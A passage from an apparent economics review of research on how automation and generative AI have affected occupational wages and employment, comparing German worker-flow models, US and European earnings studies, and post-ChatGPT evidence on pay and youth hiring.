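Demand for motor vehicle drivers fell after 1985, as did demand for close substitutes such as railway engine drivers and furniture packers. Drivers had few better jobs to move to, so their wages fell sharply relative to those in other occupations, while their share of employment slipped only from 5.6% to 5.4%. Demand for assistants rose while demand for their close substitutes fell. Workers moved in from those jobs, so assistants' share of employment rose from 0.75% to 3% with hardly any wage growth.

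The drivers' experience was more typical. In a version of the model with only demand shocks and the same elasticities everywhere, a 1% change in relative employment goes with a 0.52% change in relative wages. With the estimated elasticities, the wage change is 0.86%. At a σ of 2.1, these figures imply pass-through of about 52% and 64%. Clustering therefore made wage changes more unequal and increased wage inequality between occupations.

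Cross-elasticities account for most of this effect. In estimates that include supply shifts, the wage change for each 1% change in employment rises from 0.36% to 0.37% when only the own-elasticities differ, and to 0.45% when the cross-elasticities differ too.

### Projections from 2022

For their projections, Böhm and colleagues recalculate the flows for 2012 to 2021 using a newer list of 126 occupations, and add women, part-time workers and East Germans. They take the shocks from a 2022 survey by the research institute of the German Federal Employment Agency, in which experts assessed what share of each occupation's tasks existing technology could replace.

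The paper rescales these shares so that the shocks average zero and vary as much as the demand shocks of 1985 to 2010. Occupations with relatively few replaceable tasks therefore gain demand by construction. The size of the shocks is also an assumption, since trade and other causes contributed to the earlier ones. The division of each shock between pay and employment comes from the model.

The last column below is calculated from the other two, with σ at 2.1.

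| Occupation | Relative wage change per year | Change in employment share over ten years | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine building and operating | −1.25% | −10% | 72% |
| Building construction | +0.84% | +25% | 41% |
| IT consulting and sales | +0.54% | +21% | 35% |
| Medical laboratory occupations | +0.03% | −10% | Not meaningful |

Falling demand for machine operators mainly lowers their pay, because demand also falls in metalworking and welding, the jobs that suit them best. This accounts for 0.38 percentage points of their 1.25% annual wage loss. Employment adjusts more in construction and IT consulting, since both can attract workers from many related jobs. Wages rise in health and education, where the supply of workers responds less, and fall for accountants and auditors.

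In the laboratory occupations, falling demand would lower wages by 0.35% a year, but rising pay for doctors draws workers away and cancels the loss. In the projection, 11% of laboratory workers move into medicine and dentistry within ten years, which seems implausible because few of them have a medical degree. Past job changes may include those of qualified doctors who worked in laboratories for a time, and the model assumes that everyone in the occupation could make the same move.

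The projected gain for IT workers is uncertain for a different reason. It relies on experts' 2022 ratings of IT work as relatively hard to replace, but computer occupations now account for a disproportionate share of chatbot use.

### How the method differs from Fan's

Fan writes that elasticities in the German model differ only because occupations have different shares of employment. The formulas don't support this. Böhm and colleagues show that the cross-elasticity of occupation j with respect to k's pay equals

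−φ × τₖ × (1 + substitutability).

Substitutability is the covariance between the flows into the two occupations, after dividing each flow by the size of the destination. It is zero if every origin sends people to all occupations in proportion to their size, and employment shares alone explain the differences in elasticities only in that case. In the invented example, all three occupations are the same size, yet bookkeepers respond almost four times as strongly to payroll clerks' pay as to nurses' pay. In the German data, substitutability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in cross-elasticities (measured in logs) and nearly all the variation in own-elasticities.

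Fan's criticism is more accurate for people who start in the same occupation. The German model assumes that a person's taste for one job is unrelated to their taste for another. If payroll work becomes less attractive, bookkeepers who would have chosen it move to the other occupations in proportion to the share of bookkeepers who already choose each one. In Fan's model, where a worker's productivity is correlated across similar jobs, more of them would pick another cognitive job. The German model instead links similar jobs through the cost of switching between them.

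| | Fan | Böhm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that occupations are close | Skill ratings | Past moves |
| Average supply elasticity | 3.12 (uniform model) | 2.1 |
| Demand elasticity (σ) | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Pass-through at these averages | 30% | 50% |

About half of the gap in pass-through comes from the difference in σ. If σ were 1.34, the average German pass-through would be about 40%. The rest of the gap comes from the lower German supply elasticity, which could reflect the country, the restriction to men or the method.

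Skill ratings can link occupations that few people have moved between, but they miss licenses and other barriers to entry. Data on job changes reflect those barriers but are noisy for small occupations. For almost half of the 14,280 occupation pairs, the German sample contains no movers in at least one of the two periods compared.

The results also conflict on how easily cognitive skills transfer between occupations, which matters for AI. Fan estimates that they transfer more easily than manual skills, although with wide margins of error. In Germany, occupations with more analytical work are harder to enter or leave. Germany's reliance on formal qualifications may explain part of the difference. If bank specialists elsewhere were as immobile as those in Germany, a shock to their occupation alone would have a pass-through of about 68% even with σ at 1.34, well above Fan's average of 37% for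 AI.

### Whether past moves predict future ones

The pattern of German workers' job changes shifted slowly. Cross-elasticities calculated for 1975 to 1980 have a correlation of 0.74 with those for 2005 to 2010, and own-elasticities have a correlation of 0.75. The pattern persisted even though computers spread through offices and factories in between. Using worker flows from 2000 to 2010 instead of 1975 to 1984 leaves the historical results unchanged.

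With a correlation of 0.74, the early cross-elasticities account for only about half of the later variation, although some of the mismatch is sampling noise. The stability is also partly a result of the data, because the list of occupations stayed fixed from 1975 to 2010. Moves into new kinds of job don't appear as separate flows, and an occupation that AI creates will have no past flows at all.

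AI could also change who can do existing jobs, as computers did for accounting and inventory clerks. Past moves between occupations would then understate or overstate workers' options. The German model can calculate how workers respond when AI changes relative pay, but it assumes that the difficulty of switching between occupations doesn't change.

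## Earnings records of workers exposed to routine-task automation

The pass-through rates for the United States and Germany depend on models of how workers choose occupations. Earnings records show more directly what happened to people's pay as machines took over their tasks. Most of the American evidence shows losses, ranging from less than 1% to about a third. Much of this variation arises because some studies track workers who stay in one kind of job, while others track demographic groups, local areas, or individuals even after they leave their jobs.

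### Men who stayed in routine jobs

Cortes (2012), in *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?*, used the PSID, the American family survey that Fan also used, to follow male heads of household from 1976 to 2007. He sorted their jobs into routine (including clerical, sales, production, transportation and repair work), nonroutine cognitive (professional, technical and managerial work) and nonroutine manual (service work). Because the sample contains only men, most of the routine workers did manual work.

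Like Fan, Cortes compared each man's pay only with his own pay in the same kind of job, which removes most composition bias. By the mid-2000s, pay had fallen by 17% for routine work and risen by 25% for cognitive work, both relative to pay for manual service work, so routine pay fell by about a third relative to cognitive pay. The growing value of a college degree explains a sizable part of the cognitive gain, but the routine decline remains when Cortes allows for it.

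The gap between men who stayed in routine jobs and men who stayed in manual service jobs opened slowly, with wages growing 1.8% less for the routine workers over a typical two-year period. The next table compares men who left routine jobs with those who stayed. Its ranges cover actual wages and the wages predicted by Cortes's model.

| New job | Wage growth relative to stayers, two years | Wage growth relative to stayers, ten years |
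|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine cognitive | +6 to +12% | +14 to +16% |
| Nonroutine manual | About −14% | +5 to +12% |

Cortes (2016), *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, and a later review, Cortes (2019), *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, both report slower long-run wage growth for men who stayed in routine jobs than for those who left. Even men who moved down into service jobs eventually did better than those who stayed.

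These figures don't measure what a typical stayer would have gained by leaving, because the men who moved into cognitive jobs came disproportionately from the most able routine workers, and those who moved into service jobs from the least able. Ability here is measured by pay after adjusting for year and other characteristics. After 1990, about 13% of routine workers moved into cognitive jobs within two years, compared with 3% who moved into manual ones.

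Cortes compares types of jobs and doesn't measure technology, so his 17% figure also includes the effects of anything else that reduced the relative pay of routine work, such as competition from imports.

### Demographic groups that lost tasks

*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) ties wage changes more closely to automation. It compares wage growth between 1980 and 2016 across 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the United States.

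The supplement to the article gives the formula for the share of its tasks that a group lost, which they call task displacement. For each industry, they multiply three numbers:

share of the group's pay earned in the industry × the group's relative specialization in routine jobs there × percentage fall in the industry's labor share.

The results are then added up over all industries. The labor share is the part of an industry's income that goes to workers, and it tends to fall when machines take over tasks. Relative specialization is 1 if a group of workers is as concentrated in the industry's routine jobs as the average worker there.

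Suppose a group earns 40% of its pay in car manufacturing, where automation has cut the labor share by 20%. If its relative specialization in routine jobs is 1.5 and no other industry has automated, its task displacement is 12% (0.4 × 1.5 × 20%). A second group with the same share of pay from car manufacturing but a specialization of 0.5 has a displacement of 4%. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that relative pay falls by 12% for every 10% of tasks lost, so the 8-point gap in displacement would lower the first group's wage by roughly 10% relative to the second's.

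Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over the four decades, measured as variation in wage growth between the 500 groups. The figure excludes growing inequality within a group, for example between two men of the same age, race and education. It concerns relative pay, so it doesn't imply that automation lowered the average wage.

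Automation's share of the variation in wage changes measures how large its effects were compared with other causes. A pass-through rate instead compares those effects with the original fall in demand. If automation and every other influence had changed each group's pay by half as much, automation's share would be the same, but pass-through from the same fall in demand would be half as large.

Simple comparisons between groups can also understate the effect of automation, because ripple effects lower pay in the comparison groups too. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that estimating the full effect requires a structural model.

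Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that groups whose members do similar jobs compete more closely for tasks. They estimate the strength of this competition from how much a group's pay fell when similar groups lost tasks. Their results therefore depend on which groups they count as similar, much as Fan's results depend on his map of skills.

Labor shares may also fall for reasons other than automation. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues attribute much of the decline to sales shifting toward large, profitable companies that spend relatively little of their income on wages. If they are right, some of the measured task displacement isn't automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo respond by repeating their analysis with only the part of the decline they can link to automation, and by controlling for changes in market power and union membership.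 The relationship between task displacement and wages remains, so superstar companies are unlikely to explain most of it. It is still hard to rule out other changes that hurt the same groups in the same industries.

Using a survey of workers in France between 2005 and 2016, *Routine-biased technical change can fail* finds that contracts and work arrangements explain wage differences almost entirely, while tasks explain little. This is weak evidence against the American results, because France sets wages differently and the study covers only 11 years. Automation might also affect pay by changing the contracts that employers offer, in which case controlling for contracts would hide part of its effect.

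### Robots and local wages

In an earlier article, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from the industries it specialized in and how quickly those industries adopted robots. To avoid confusing the effect of robots with local business conditions, they used robot adoption in European countries to predict adoption in the United States.

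Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's average wage by about 0.8% relative to other areas, and lowered the share of adults with a job by about 0.4 percentage points. The estimated national effects are roughly half as large, because areas without robots also benefit from cheaper goods.

An area's average wage doesn't show how the loss was divided among its workers, many of whom do work that robots can't. If the whole 0.8% loss had fallen on a tenth of the workers, they would have lost 8%. But nurses and shop assistants in the same town may also have lost pay because factory workers competed for their jobs or had less to spend.

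Results from Europe are more mixed. Kogan and colleagues note that Graetz and Michaels found higher productivity from robots in 17 countries and little evidence that local demand for labor fell.

In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2023), Bessen, Goos and colleagues compared employees of Dutch companies that had just spent heavily on automation with employees of companies that did so later. Over five years, people already employed when the spending happened lost nearly a tenth of one year's earnings, or about 2% of what they would have earned in that time. Most of the loss came from days without work after leaving the company. Wage rates barely changed, so automation had little effect on the pay of workers who kept their jobs.

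### American workers' tax records

Kogan and colleagues measure new technology directly, scoring patents by how much they differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones. They call the top 10% breakthroughs. GPT-4 classified about 62% of the tasks in US job descriptions as routine. They count a breakthrough as labor-saving for an occupation if its text closely resembles the occupation's routine tasks, and as labor-augmenting if it resembles the nonroutine tasks.

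The same invention can count as labor-augmenting for one occupation and labor-saving for another, as a patented process for copying DNA does for biochemists and laboratory technicians, respectively. Amazon's patent for one-click buying most closely matches the routine tasks of order clerks. After a wave of such patents in the 1990s, order clerks' average hourly pay fell by about 20% relative to that of other clerks.

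Exposure varies by occupation, industry and year because companies in different industries patent different things. Kogan and colleagues can therefore compare workers in the same occupation across industries, and workers in the same industry across occupations. They linked Social Security earnings records for 1981 to 2016 with survey data on occupations, yielding about 1.2 million observations of workers aged 25 to 55. The outcome is a worker's total earnings over the next five years compared with the previous three, counting earnings from all employers and including periods without a job.

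Kogan and colleagues compare workers at the 90th percentile of exposure with workers at the median. They find that labor-saving patents lowered earnings by 1.7 to 2.3%, depending on the method. The loss was similar for college graduates and other workers, and it occurred in both manufacturing and services. Workers in jobs that rely mainly on interpersonal skills had hardly any loss.

Labor-augmenting patents also lowered the earnings of people already in the occupation by 0.6 to 1.3%. The table shows how both effects differ by age and by pay relative to others in the same occupation and industry.

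| Workers | Effect of labor-saving patents | Effect of labor-augmenting patents |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–35 | −2.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 35–45 | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Aged 45–55 | −2.8% | −1.8% |
| Lowest-paid quarter | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| 25th–50th percentile | −1.7% | −0.9% |
| 50th–75th percentile | −2.1% | −1.1% |
| 75th–95th percentile | −2.3% | −2.0% |
| Top 5% | −2.6% | −4.6% |

Labor-augmenting patents hurt the best-paid workers most. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to these workers' skill with the old technology, some of which becomes obsolete when a new one arrives. For example, an architect who is unusually good at estimating building costs by hand loses an advantage when software can do it, even if the firm then wants more architects. Earnings also tend to fall back after an unusually good year, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the comparison is between workers with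 similar past earnings and the losses from labor-saving patents are not concentrated among the best-paid.

The earnings loss from labor-saving patents may be larger for older workers, although Kogan and colleagues describe the effect as unrelated to age. Their second method predicts exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, to rule out inventions that respond to conditions in the occupation itself. With this method, the loss is 3.2% for the oldest group and 2.1% for the youngest, a statistically significant difference.

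The 2% average decline in earnings also includes much larger losses for a few workers. High exposure to labor-saving patents raised the probability of job loss by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. Job loss means leaving an employer and having earnings growth in the bottom fifth. Earnings fell by an average of 94 log points (about 61%) for workers who lost jobs, so the extra job losses account for about half of the average decline. The definition probably includes some people who chose to work less, but the results suggest that most workers lost far less than 2%, while a few lost more than half of their earnings.

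These are direct effects on exposed workers compared with others in their industry, so they leave out the productivity effect. Kogan and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's overall exposure raised the earnings of everyone in it by about 2.5% over five years. A highly exposed worker in a fast-innovating industry could therefore have a net gain in earnings.

### Newcomers and established workers

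The harm from labor-augmenting patents seems to conflict with what happened to the occupation as a whole. The table shows ten-year changes within an occupation in one industry, again comparing high exposure with the median.

| Outcome | Labor-saving patents | Labor-augmenting patents |
|---|---|---|
| Total wage bill | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Employment | −3.9% | +8.3% |
| Average earnings | −0.7% | +0.8% |

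The last figure isn't clearly different from zero. After labor-augmenting patents, employers hired more people but average earnings barely changed, because newcomers gained while established workers lost. Newcomers earned 2.4 to 4.1% more than similar established workers had earned before. That estimate is less certain than the others, since it rests on about 57,500 observations and people choose which occupations to enter. Newcomers' pay didn't change after labor-saving patents, which makes sense if they could find equally good work elsewhere and so would not have accepted less.

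The first column also shows composition bias. Average earnings fell by 0.7% over ten years, while the workers whom Kogan and colleagues followed lost about 2% over five years. The two figures measure slightly different things, so the gap gives only a rough estimate of the bias.

In Europe, automation may have hurt newcomers more than established workers. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues examined German workers between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, mainly because companies hired fewer young people. Established workers usually stayed with their employer, and many changed occupation there. Kogan and colleagues summarize the wage results as positive for established workers and negative for newcomers, the opposite of what they found for labor-augmenting patents. They suggest that differences between American and European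 labor market institutions could explain the conflict.

France also adjusted mainly through hiring. Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2026) used records of about 1.9 million workers from 1984 to 2021 in *The Anatomy of Polarization*. Before 1994, movement into and out of employment raised routine jobs' share of employment by about 0.25 percentage points a year. After 1994, it lowered the share by about 0.1 points a year. The change was concentrated in clerical, administrative and supervisory jobs. Net moves from routine into professional and managerial jobs stayed at just over 0.5 points a year throughout, and there was no net movement from routine into manual jobs.

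Cerina and colleagues don't estimate wage effects, but their results suggest that researchers can overestimate how much an occupation's established workers gained by moving if they infer it from the occupation's falling employment.

### Why the estimates differ

The table brings the main results together. The exposure differences aren't equivalent, so the rows don't rank the technologies by harm.

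| Whose pay | Difference in exposure | Pay difference |
|---|---|---|
| US men who stayed in the same kind of job, 1976 to mid-2000s | Routine instead of manual service work | −17% |
| US demographic groups, 1980–2016 | 10% more tasks lost | −12% |
| US commuting zones, 1990–2007 | One more robot per thousand workers | −0.8% |
| US workers, over five years | 90th percentile instead of median for labor-saving patents | −2% |
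| Dutch workers, over five years | Employer automates | About −2% |

The first two rows are closer when converted to annual rates, at about 0.6% and 0.4% a year. The patent result can't be converted this way because it measures exposure to a single year's patents. An order clerk in the 1990s faced several such years in a row, but adding up a 2% loss for each would probably overstate the total. An occupation with many patents one year tends to have many the next, so the 2% already includes some of the effect of the next year's patents.

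Even with identical exposure, the estimated effect can differ several-fold depending on which workers are followed. In a hypothetical area, 100 workers each earn $50,000. Ten are machinists, all from a demographic group with 30 workers in the area. Automation cuts machinists' pay to $45,000. Seven stay, two take other jobs at $46,000 and one stops working. Nobody else's pay changes.

| Whose average pay | Change |
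|---|---|
| Machinists who stay | −10% |
| Everyone who started as a machinist, counting the lost job as zero | −19% |
| Employed members of the demographic group | −3.0% |
| Everyone employed in the area | −0.9% |

Each figure is correct, but none is the pass-through rate, which also depends on the 30% fall in the number of machinists and the demand elasticity (σ). With σ at 1.34, the rate is about 31% (10/(10 + 30/1.34)).

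A demographic group's average wage includes the new pay of members who changed occupation. This makes it useful for measuring the group's total loss, but it combines the wage cut in the old job with the gain from changing occupation. Earnings records that follow individuals also combine the two, and they include the effect of time out of work, which is not a wage change.

Kogan and colleagues' estimates for whole occupations within industries come closest to what the formula needs because they include both earnings and employment. With σ at 1.34, the changes after labor-saving patents imply pass-through of about 20%. Their alternative method, based on earlier breakthroughs in other fields, gives a larger fall in average earnings (1.7%) and a smaller fall in employment (2.7%), which implies pass-through of 45%. However, that employment estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

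Even a precise figure wouldn't be the pass-through rate for an occupation. A payroll clerk who moves from a bank to a hospital changes industries but is still a payroll clerk. Workers can leave an occupation in one industry more easily than they can leave the occupation altogether, which lowers pass-through. Employers and customers can probably also substitute away from an occupation in one industry more easily than from the whole occupation, which raises it.

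In slides on the project, Kogan and colleagues fit a model jointly to the earnings, employment and productivity results. They estimate a supply elasticity of 0.73 for routine tasks and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1.19, which imply pass-through of about 62%. That is well above Fan's average of 35% for automation, partly because they assume that established workers can't change occupation and only newcomers adjust. This assumption is more reasonable over their five-year horizon than over Fan's two decades.

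## Wages and employment since generative AI arrived

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists have less than four years of data on pay and employment under generative AI. The main studies disagree about what has changed. American wage data suggest lower pay in exposed occupations but no fewer jobs, while payroll records suggest fewer jobs for young people in those occupations and almost no change in pay. In Denmark, earnings and hours have hardly changed for workers who use chatbots.

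### Lower pay with no detectable loss of jobs

The evidence for lower pay comes mainly from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026). It uses the Eloundou ratings to compare American occupations before and after 2022 in knowledge-intensive industries, such as finance, information and professional services. It compares occupations within the same industry and year, so an industry-wide slump doesn't count as an effect of AI. It also allows pay to change differently in occupations that suit remote work.

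The first dataset is an official survey covering 431 occupations from 2018 to 2025. Pay in more and less exposed occupations followed similar paths until 2022. By 2025, the median hourly wage in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen by 4.9% relative to those at the 10th. Employment showed no detectable change.

The second dataset comes from Revelio, a company that compiles online résumés and job advertisements. It runs to June 2026 and allows comparisons between occupations within the same firm. Over the same range of exposure, advertised pay had fallen by 8.7% by 2026 and starting pay by 10.8%. The fall in advertised pay is the more direct evidence, because Revelio estimates most starting pay from the job title, employer, location and similar details.

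| New positions | Relative change in starting pay by 2026 |
|---|---|
| All | −10.8% |
| Junior | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −3.2% |
| Senior | −1.8% (not statistically significant) |

The estimated decline in pay is at most 7.5% within each of the three ranks, compared with 10.8% for all positions, so at least three points of the overall decline must come from something other than lower pay within ranks. The samples differ slightly, but there may also be composition bias if new positions in exposed occupations shifted toward junior ranks, which pay about 40% less than mid-level ones. Azar and colleagues found that controlling for new workers' sex, race, education and experience barely changed the overall estimate, but a worker's experience is not the same as the rank of the job. Junior workers aren't necessarily young either, and the largest estimated decline was among those over 40.

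The estimated wage decline in the official data depends heavily on statistical weights. The main estimates use weights that make exposed and unexposed jobs more alike in industry, type of occupation and suitability for remote work. They show an average decline of 4.6% for 2023 to 2025. The decline is about 1.3% without these weights and about 6.8% with weights from a different statistical model. In the official data, the wage gap shrank from 6.7% in 2024 to 4.9% in 2025, while in the Revelio data it grew every year.

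Azar and colleagues tested whether a slump in particular occupations, such as programming, explains the result. They compared groups of workers in the same occupation whose mix of more detailed jobs before ChatGPT differed between firms and cities, which removes the effect of anything that happened to the occupation as a whole within a firm or a city. The estimated effect of each unit of exposure on starting pay almost doubled in this comparison, which counts against the slump explanation.

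Workers who list generative AI skills on their profiles have starting pay 8 to 9% higher than others in the same firm, occupation and city. Yet starting pay fell more steeply with AI exposure in groups where some workers list such skills than in groups where none do. A worker can therefore earn more than colleagues by knowing how to use AI, even as pay in the occupation falls. The premium may also reflect ability, as the pay gap between Danish chatbot users and non-users did.

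*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), another study of lower pay, comes from the investment company Apollo Global Management and compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5 on a measure based on Claude conversations. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) covered the paper in mid-2026.

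This adds little to the evidence, because only 11 occupations reached the 0.5 threshold, according to 凤凰网. The paper's most striking figure, a 24.3% relative decline for exposed service workers, must be based on only a few of them. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute considered the sample too small to be convincing. He also said that if AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies may spend the savings on other workers, in which case part of the wage gap would come from gains in unexposed jobs.

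### Fewer young workers with little change in pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by their Eloundou exposure ratings. After November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

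The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025) put the decline at 16%, but that figure adjusts for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so it isn't comparable with the new one. By the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next 11 months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues no longer lead with the adjusted estimates, which changed more than the simple comparison did when the team improved its data processing.

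The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in unexposed ones, so the people affected are mostly those who never got a job in an exposed occupation. German manufacturers adjusted to robots in a similar way, by hiring fewer young workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined how people use Claude in each occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use, holding augmenting use and total use constant. Augmenting use had no clear relationship with employment in this age group, but each additional standard deviation of it was associated with about 2 points more employment growth among workers in their forties. This fits the view that AI replaces junior work and helps experienced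 workers, although the split between automating and augmenting use is an imperfect guide to what employers need.

Base pay followed similar paths in exposed and unexposed occupations. An average could hide lower pay if employers hired fewer low-paid beginners, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Among new hires, young people's starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure, and older people's rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences were small compared with the change in employment. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so employers could have cut total pay without any change in these records.

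The employment gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, it fell 2.2 points behind, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and some of the young people they didn't hire may have found work elsewhere.

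The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations gained about 25 points on unexposed ones in the survey but lost 7 in the ADP data. A change in the survey's population weights explains some of the difference. The evidence of fewer entry-level jobs is therefore strong for office-based industries but weak for the economy as a whole.

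### Danish users and workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard know which Danish workplaces encourage chatbot use, so they can make a comparison that the ADP records don't allow. Young people's employment also fell in exposed occupations there, but it fell no more at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at others. Wage bills, hiring and departures at the encouraging workplaces didn't change relative to others either. These results held even where employers also bought their own chatbots and trained staff to use them.

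If chatbots were letting employers do without beginners, the decline should be larger where employers have adopted them. The Danish result therefore suggests another cause, unless employers without chatbots are also hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon. American evidence is less direct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most for their size. Those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

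Chatbot users' earnings also kept pace with those of similar non-users in all 11 occupations. Rigid pay does not obviously explain this, because most of these workers negotiate with their employer every year. Software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is relatively flexible, fared no differently from teachers, whose pay is set centrally.

The flat earnings records alone are weak evidence about how much of workers' time savings reached their pay. Users saved 3% of their time on average in Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 version, and the later results rule out earnings gains above 2%, so the records show only that less than about two-thirds of the savings reached pay. The much lower figure of about a tenth comes from users' own estimates. Users who save more than an hour a day are a stronger test, because that is over 12% of an eight-hour day, and they had no detectable earnings gain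 either.

Chatbots have changed what people do at work. About 85% of users spend at least some of the time they save on other tasks. Where employers promote chatbots, about 17% of users have entirely new tasks, compared with 8% where employers do nothing. These new tasks include checking AI output and fitting the tools into existing systems. This job transformation could explain why recorded hours haven't fallen.

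Users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release. Those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points above that of other employed Danes, and about 3 of those points came from moving into better-paid occupations. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because people who change jobs often get a raise and most of the comparison group stayed in theirs. The survey also covered only people working in the 11 exposed occupations in 2024, so it can't show how users who left those occupations fared.

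### Where the results conflict

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Who is compared | Data until | Relative pay | Relative employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, official survey | Workers at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure | 2025 | −4.9% | No detectable change |
| Azar and colleagues, Revelio | New positions at the same percentiles | June 2026 | −10.8% | Not applicable |
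| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | People aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | Little difference | −19% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and similar non-users | December 2024 | Within 2% of zero | No detectable change |

The American studies hardly conflict on total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large fall in their employment barely changes the total. Employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall. Azar and colleagues' survey data don't separate young workers, so a fall among them could easily go unnoticed. Azar and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hampole and co-authors as finding small overall effects of AI exposure on employment.

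Two studies disagree about new hires' pay. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay for junior positions fell by 7.5%, while the study using ADP data found no obvious relationship between exposure and starting pay for young hires. Employers can change starting pay more easily than existing contracts, but this doesn't explain the disagreement because both studies cover new hires. Firm size doesn't explain it either, because ADP's clients are mostly large and Azar and colleagues found the biggest pay declines at firms with more than 250 employees.

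Two other differences might explain the discrepancy. First, ADP records what firms actually pay, while Revelio's figures are advertised or estimated, and an employer that advertises a lower salary may still pay more to the person it wants. Second, the least exposed occupations in the ADP study include cleaners and manual workers across all industries, whereas Azar and colleagues compare jobs within the same knowledge-intensive firms. If real pay also grew slowly for manual workers, slow growth in exposed jobs would not stand out in the ADP data. Comparing actual starting salaries within firms would settle the question better than either source.

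Chen, Kane and colleagues found that earnings rose in highly exposed American occupations. This is hard to reconcile with a 4.9% fall, though they studied the whole economy and not only knowledge-intensive industries. Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, in *Labor, Despite AI*, also found that exposed workers gained on average relative to others. The gains were largest in occupations where firms do their own AI research instead of buying ready-made tools, a difference that exposure scores based only on tasks do not capture.

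*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) found that AI exposure predicts slightly higher wages, but this may only be because well-paid jobs are more exposed.

The choice of exposure score matters less for young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with five other scores, and employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13% each time. Azar and colleagues still found a decline in starting pay when they replaced the Eloundou ratings with a measure of Claude use.

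Denmark differs from the United States in wage bargaining, income support for people without work, and other ways that could matter. Daron Acemoglu, quoted by 凤凰网, expects AI to lower American pay more than employment, partly because the social safety net is weak. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before the period covered by the largest American estimates. But timing can't explain the whole difference between the two countries' results, since Azar and colleagues found a 6.7% wage gap already in 2024.

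Pay in Denmark's exposed occupations could have fallen for users and non-users alike, even though these occupations' share of total earnings held steady at 20%. If their pay had fallen by 5% with no change in hours, that share would have slipped only to 19.2%. A fall as large as the American one would be easy to overlook.

### Changes that began before ChatGPT

Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was already falling relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. During the pandemic, office work continued while many other jobs stopped, so young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points of the decline reversed the pandemic gain by November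 2022, and the other 17 came after ChatGPT's release.

The decline continued for more than three years, so it is unlikely to be entirely a correction after pandemic hiring, which should have stopped once employment returned to its earlier level. A lasting change that happened to begin around the same time, such as remote work making beginners harder to train, could still explain it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by controlling for other characteristics of each occupation. The table covers firms present in the data since 2018 and shows standard errors in parentheses.

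| Occupation characteristics held constant | Employment of people aged 22–25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points (3.6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points (4.1) |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 points (4.6) |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points (5.3) |
| All three | −8.0 points (5.7) |

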